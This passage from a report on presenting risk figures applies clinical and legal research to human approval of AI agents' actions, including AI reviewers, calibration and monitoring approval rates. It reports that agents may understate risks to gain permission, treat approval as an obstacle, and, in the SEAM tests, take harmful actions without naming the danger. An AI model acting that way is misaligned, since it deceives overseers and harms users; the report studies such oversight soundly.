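Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, partly because comments per review also fell, by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and developers updated the agents during the study. The researchers had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code improved. Reviewers gained experience as the agents changed, so the two explanations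 are hard to separate even though the researchers adjusted statistically for the date.

None of these reviewers saw a risk figure, so the study does not test whether people get used to a stated risk. Researchers could rate a sample of early and late code for faults without knowing when the agent wrote it. A rise in approvals would be more worrying if the late code was as faulty as the early code.

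### When the system rates its own proposal

Unlike bail scores, which aren't trained to get defendants released, agents are trained to finish tasks, and an agent that understates a risk may get permission more often. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such training creates pressure to treat the approval step as an obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each give the approval decision to a separate AI reviewer.

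Anthropic also hides the agent's messages from the reviewer, so that a claim in them, such as that the user has already agreed, can't influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer judged overreaching actions less well when it saw those messages and the results of earlier actions. Human users, by contrast, can read the agent's account of what it is doing before they approve.

People also have little time for each request. In an example from OpenAI, an agent took 10,000 actions, 720 of which would have needed the user's permission under manual approval. Hossain's volunteers typically spent 33 seconds on each of the most informative requests. At that pace, a user would need over six and a half hours to review all 720. With the AI reviewer, only three requests reached the user.

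Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making this kind of automated review the default for many of its users. A person who sees only the few requests that an AI reviewer has rejected is judging a more dangerous set than before, so someone used to approving 97% of requests would need to become stricter.

### How reliable are the models' own figures?

The percentage a language model gives may not reflect how often it is wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely their answers were to be correct, and found that the ratings depended more on how firmly a model was committed to an answer than on whether the answer was right. If the same applies to actions, an agent might understate the risk of a plan it has settled on.

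A well-calibrated risk figure can still be of little use for finding mistakes. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time could state a 25% chance of error for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) gives an example in which a well-calibrated confidence score does vary between answers, but using it to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% still means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

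These results are about wrong answers. Checking a stated risk of harm takes far more data, because serious harm is rare. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, 10,000 actions will produce only about ten harmful ones. *CORA* (2026), a research system for agents that operate phones, partly avoids this problem by giving each action a score from 0 to 1 and setting a cut-off to limit how often harmful actions go ahead. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't have to mean a 30% risk. That works when a machine applies the cut-off, but a person who saw "0.3" would probably read it as a probability.

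Agents can also fail to mention a risk. *SEAM* (2026) tested eight set-ups of AI models that operate a computer on the user's behalf. When the person had already stated the danger but made the request anyway, the agents took the harmful action in 6% to 81% of runs, depending on the set-up. In every set-up, the agent's messages did not name the risk in about three-quarters or more of those harmful runs. If any mention of the person's condition, such as pregnancy, counts as a warning, the share of harmful runs without a warning falls to between 44% and 86%.

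Even an accurate reviewer would produce many false alarms if dangerous requests were rare. In early tests, Anthropic's AI reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. Suppose a developer used a reviewer with those error rates to put warning labels on requests, and one request in 1,000 was dangerous. Out of 100,000 requests, it would label about 83 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones. A user who approved every labelled request would be right about five times out of six, and could easily come to treat the label as routine. But a labelled request would still be about 170 times as likely to be dangerous as the average request.

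## Tested ways of presenting a risk figure

A user who has started to ignore an agent's warning labels might respond differently if the same risk were presented another way. Psychologists and medical researchers have often compared different wordings and displays of the same risk, mostly in studies of clinicians, patients and mock jurors.

### Percentages, frequencies and answer scales

*Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that clinicians who assess psychiatric patients perceived a much higher risk of violence when the probability was written as "2 out of 10" than as "20%". In a follow-up study, *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". With the first wording, about twice as many refused to discharge the patient, according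 to a summary by the software company Turtl.

Slovic and colleagues think frequencies bring more frightening images to mind than percentages do. A reader of "20 out of 100" may picture twenty violent people, while "20%" may suggest one patient who will probably harm nobody. The images could make violence seem more likely, which raises p in the threshold formula, or make it seem worse, which raises L. Either way, a hospital that changed its reports from frequencies to percentages might discharge many more patients at the same stated risk.

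The scale people use to give their own estimates matters too. Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians gave lower probabilities of violence when the answer scale offered more small values. An earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, had found a similar effect and suggested that people don't hold a consistent numerical probability in mind. This makes perceived risk hard to measure. Green and Chen's predictors answered in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a borrower had a 4% risk had to choose 0% or 10%. The scale may have contributed to their overestimates of default, but it can't explain why estimates fell when the percentage appeared, because both groups used the same scale.

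Leaving out the number can cause larger errors. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* describes an experiment in which mock jurors read expert testimony about a defendant's risk of violence. Those who read only "medium risk", or only which interventions the defendant needed, severely overestimated the likelihood. Adding pictures or examples of base rates to testimony that gave a number did not change perceived risk. Jurors made similar decisions about sentencing and release whichever version they read.

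### The chance of harm and the chance of no harm

A 26% chance of violence can also be stated as a 74% chance of no violence. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, tested both wordings in decisions about holding someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will. People generally chose to commit the patient when they read the 26% version and to release the patient when they read the 74% version. The wording mattered most at moderate risks, where a small influence is more likely to change the decision.

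*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a large review of health research by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, confirms that describing a probability as a gain or a loss affects how large it seems and how people feel about it. So does writing it as "1 in X", adding an anecdote, or drawing only the people harmed. The evidence that such changes affect people's intentions or behaviour is far weaker.

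Stating both sides is an obvious remedy. The chest-pain leaflet did this, but its trial doesn't show whether the second number helped, because the comparison group got no leaflet.

### Absolute and relative risk

If a drug lowers the risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%, its maker can say that it halves the risk (a *relative* reduction) or that it prevents fractures in 5 people out of 100 (an *absolute* reduction). Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies, compared the two. People understood them about equally well, but they perceived relative reductions as larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and found them more persuasive (by 0.66). Health professionals responded much as the public did.

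The review also found that people understood frequencies better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations, when the numbers concerned diagnostic or screening tests. None of the comparisons measured what people did afterwards.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, asked 2,978 volunteers to imagine having high cholesterol and being offered statins costing $50 a month. Before seeing any figures, participants rated how much they would mind heart disease, the expense and taking a daily pill. Each then saw the benefit in one of six formats, all based on a ten-year risk of 6% that statins would cut by 30%, to 4.2%. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats.

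The researchers combined the earlier ratings into a single measure of how strongly each person's values favoured treatment. The predicted shares choosing statins were:

| How strongly the person's values favoured treatment | Absolute formats | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (lower quartile) | 46.4% | 66.3% |
| Middling (median) | 55.1% | 76.3% |
| Strongly (upper quartile) | 62.7% | 83.5% |

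People who saw the relative figure and whose values weakly favoured treatment were slightly more likely to choose it than people who saw an absolute figure and whose values strongly favoured it. The format therefore affected choices at least as much as a large difference in values did. Participants in every group were about equally confident in their decisions. Nearly two-thirds had at least 17 years of education, so poor schooling is unlikely to explain the effect of the format.

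A relative reduction doesn't show the starting risk, and some participants may have imagined one well above 6%. In that case, the format changed their beliefs about the benefit rather than their tolerance of risk. Stating the starting risk first fixes this problem. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids, reports that giving a baseline and then the increase lowers perceived risk.

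### Plain, contextualized and grouped displays

Colour and layout can also change how serious a result looks. Fraccaro, Vigo and colleagues (2018), in *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals*, showed made-up results from 28 blood and other tests to 20 kidney-transplant patients. Each patient saw low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk cases in three displays. The plain display gave each value beside its normal range. The contextualized one added a coloured bar showing where the value fell, and the grouped one put abnormal results together. Patients said whether they would call a doctor immediately, seek an appointment within four weeks, or wait for their next appointment in three months.

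The 20 patients' answers matched the kidney specialists' judgement in 52% of cases with the plain display, 55% with the contextualized display and 45% with the grouped display. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each display had only 60 answers. Across all the displays, 13 of the patients chose to wait at least once when they should have acted.

The researchers inferred perceived risk from the chosen action, so the study can't distinguish between misunderstanding a risk and tolerating it. A patient who understood that a result was worrying but was content to wait three months counted as having misread it.

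*Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a review of 18 articles, also found no single best format. Bars with a mark showing where results become worrying did make fewer people want to contact their doctor than numbers alone, which is an improvement if the result is harmless. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) found across 39 studies that visual cues can clarify results, but can also exaggerate minor deviations or fail to signal serious ones.

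### The warning required in Wisconsin

An institution can also attach a warning about a risk figure's limits instead of changing its format. Wisconsin courts have to do this because of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis, who was charged over a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from criminal records and an interview. The trial judge mentioned the assessment and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

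Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose method was a trade secret. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps its method of calculating the scores secret;
- the scores rely on group data and can't identify particular high-risk individuals;
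- nobody has checked the tool's accuracy on a Wisconsin population;
- studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its developers designed it for decisions that the corrections department makes after sentencing.

A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted the notice would not work. The notice doesn't specify how strong the criticisms are, so a judge who reads it can't tell whether to discount a high score slightly or ignore it. Judges also can't inspect the method, and they work in a system that encourages them to use such tools.

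Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed how likely participants thought reoffending was and how confident they were, but not whether they would grant bail. Participants also didn't get better at identifying who had reoffended. Using plainer language or telling them that the machine's accuracy was low made no real difference.

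The participants' estimates changed without changing their decisions, as happened with the surgeons in Sacks's study. However, these participants were lay people deciding on bail, whereas the notice is for judges passing sentence.

Only a much stronger treatment changed decisions. When the researchers added prominent graphical warnings, gave participants feedback and paid them for correct answers, they followed the machine's advice less often. But they followed it less when it was closer to the truth, so the warnings did harm. A general warning gives people a reason to distrust every prediction but doesn't help them identify the wrong ones. By contrast, the wording that improved people's estimates of language models' answers varied with the model's confidence in each answer.

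Changing the risk figure may work better than printing a warning beside it. In *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions*, an experiment about detaining sex offenders after their prison terms, adjusting the statistical estimate affected decisions. If a tool's makers know it overstates the risk for some group, correcting the estimate for that group is probably more useful than adding a warning.

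### Design choices for AI systems

These results suggest several ways to present the risk of an action that an AI agent proposes. In the table, "tested" means tested with people in the setting listed, because there is no published evidence on any of these choices using agents' proposals.

| Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give a number as well as a label | Tested with mock jurors: a label alone led to overestimates, but decisions did not differ |
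| Give absolute risks, with the starting risk | Tested for hypothetical medical choices: relative figures alone changed decisions |
| Separate the estimate from the recommendation | Inferred |
| Name the harm, time span and comparison group | Inferred |
| Give the risk of refusing as well | Tested with urologists: estimates varied less, recommendations for surgery did not clearly change |
| Have the user set a threshold before seeing the figure | Inferred |
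| Track acceptance at each stated risk | Inferred |

Take the agent that wants to run a command to free up disk space. Instead of an orange badge or "0.5% risk", its request could read: "Of 1,000 clean-ups like this on computers without a backup, 5 deleted a file the user needed within a week, and 995 did not. Of 1,000 users who declined, 20 ran out of space within a week and lost unsaved work." (The numbers are invented.)

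A bare percentage leaves out what might happen and whether the user could undo it. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* advises doctors to give a harm's probability and describe its nature, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The time span also matters, because a constant 1% risk per day becomes about 26% over 30 days. So does the group the figure is based on, since a figure for all users may be far too low for someone without a backup.

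The second sentence of the request gives the risk of refusing. Without it, the user has to guess that risk, as surgeons apparently did when a calculator gave only the risk of operating. The statement also contains no advice. The agent can put any recommendation on a separate line with its reasons, because Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when they received a new recommendation with the same risk scores. Separating the two lets the user accept the estimate and reject the advice, although the recommendation will still have some influence. It also lets the developer show some users the estimate alone and measure the difference.

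A user could also decide in advance how much risk to accept, for example no more than 1 in 1,000 for deleting files that can't be restored. People can answer such a question. *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* reports a survey asking 26 judges where they would set the limit for short-term civil commitment. But people may not keep to the limit they set. Carling's participants stated their values first, and the format still moved their choices by about 20 percentage points. Emergency doctors also appear to discharge patients at higher risks than they say they would accept. It is therefore safer for the software to compare each stated risk with the user's limit than to rely on the user to remember it. If the estimates are unreliable, the user should still have to review actions below the limit.

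### When approvals rise from 40% to 70%

Garrett and Monahan recommend continuing to monitor how judges use risk assessments after a court adopts them. A company could do the same for an AI agent by recording how often users approve actions at each stated risk.

Suppose its users received 500 requests with stated risks of 4% to 6% in January and approved 200 of them, or 40%. In July they received another 500 and approved 350, or 70%. With that many requests, chance is a very unlikely explanation. It looks as though users have come to accept a risk that they used to refuse, but the *case mix* may have changed:

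| Type of action | January: approved / requested | July: approved / requested |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | 80 / 100 (80%) | 320 / 400 (80%) |
| Can't be undone | 120 / 400 (30%) | 30 / 100 (30%) |
| All | 200 / 500 (40%) | 350 / 500 (70%) |

In this example, users treated each type of action as before, and approvals rose only because the agent proposed more actions that can be undone. The company should also check whether the stated risks fell from near 6% to near 4% within the band. It should check whether the same people were making the decisions too, because approvals would rise if cautious users left in March, even if nobody changed their mind.

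If the mix stayed the same and approvals rose for both types, the next thing to check is the *benefit*. If an approved action saves 10 minutes and a harmful one takes 200 minutes to repair, the acceptance threshold is 10/210, or 4.8%. If an update lets each action save 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 20/220, or 9.1%, and users should approve everything in the band. As with the bank that charged higher interest, the threshold rises because approval is worth more. To test for this, the company can compare January and July actions that saved similar amounts of time and would have taken about as long to repair.

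The stated risk may also be poorly calibrated. If the risk is still about 5%, roughly 17 or 18 of the 350 actions approved in July should have caused harm. If only four did, the stated figure may now be too high, perhaps because the agent improved after its makers calculated the risk. Users who noticed this would be right to approve more actions.

Four harmful actions could also mean that users had learned to approve the safer requests, since the company sees no outcome for the ones they refuse. But unlike a court, a software company can often test a refused command by running it on a copy of the user's files. Doing this for a random sample of refusals would show whether the 5% figure was still right for the whole band.

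If all three checks find no change, the company could ask users to estimate the risk just after a random sample of approvals, using the same answer scale in January and July. Users who now say 1% have changed their beliefs, and they are wrong if the real risk is still 5%. If users still say 5% and approve anyway, their threshold has probably risen.

Monthly figures would help explain why. A slow climb from 40% to 70% would fit normalization, while a jump in the week the company changed "5 in 100" to "5%" would suggest that the new wording was responsible.
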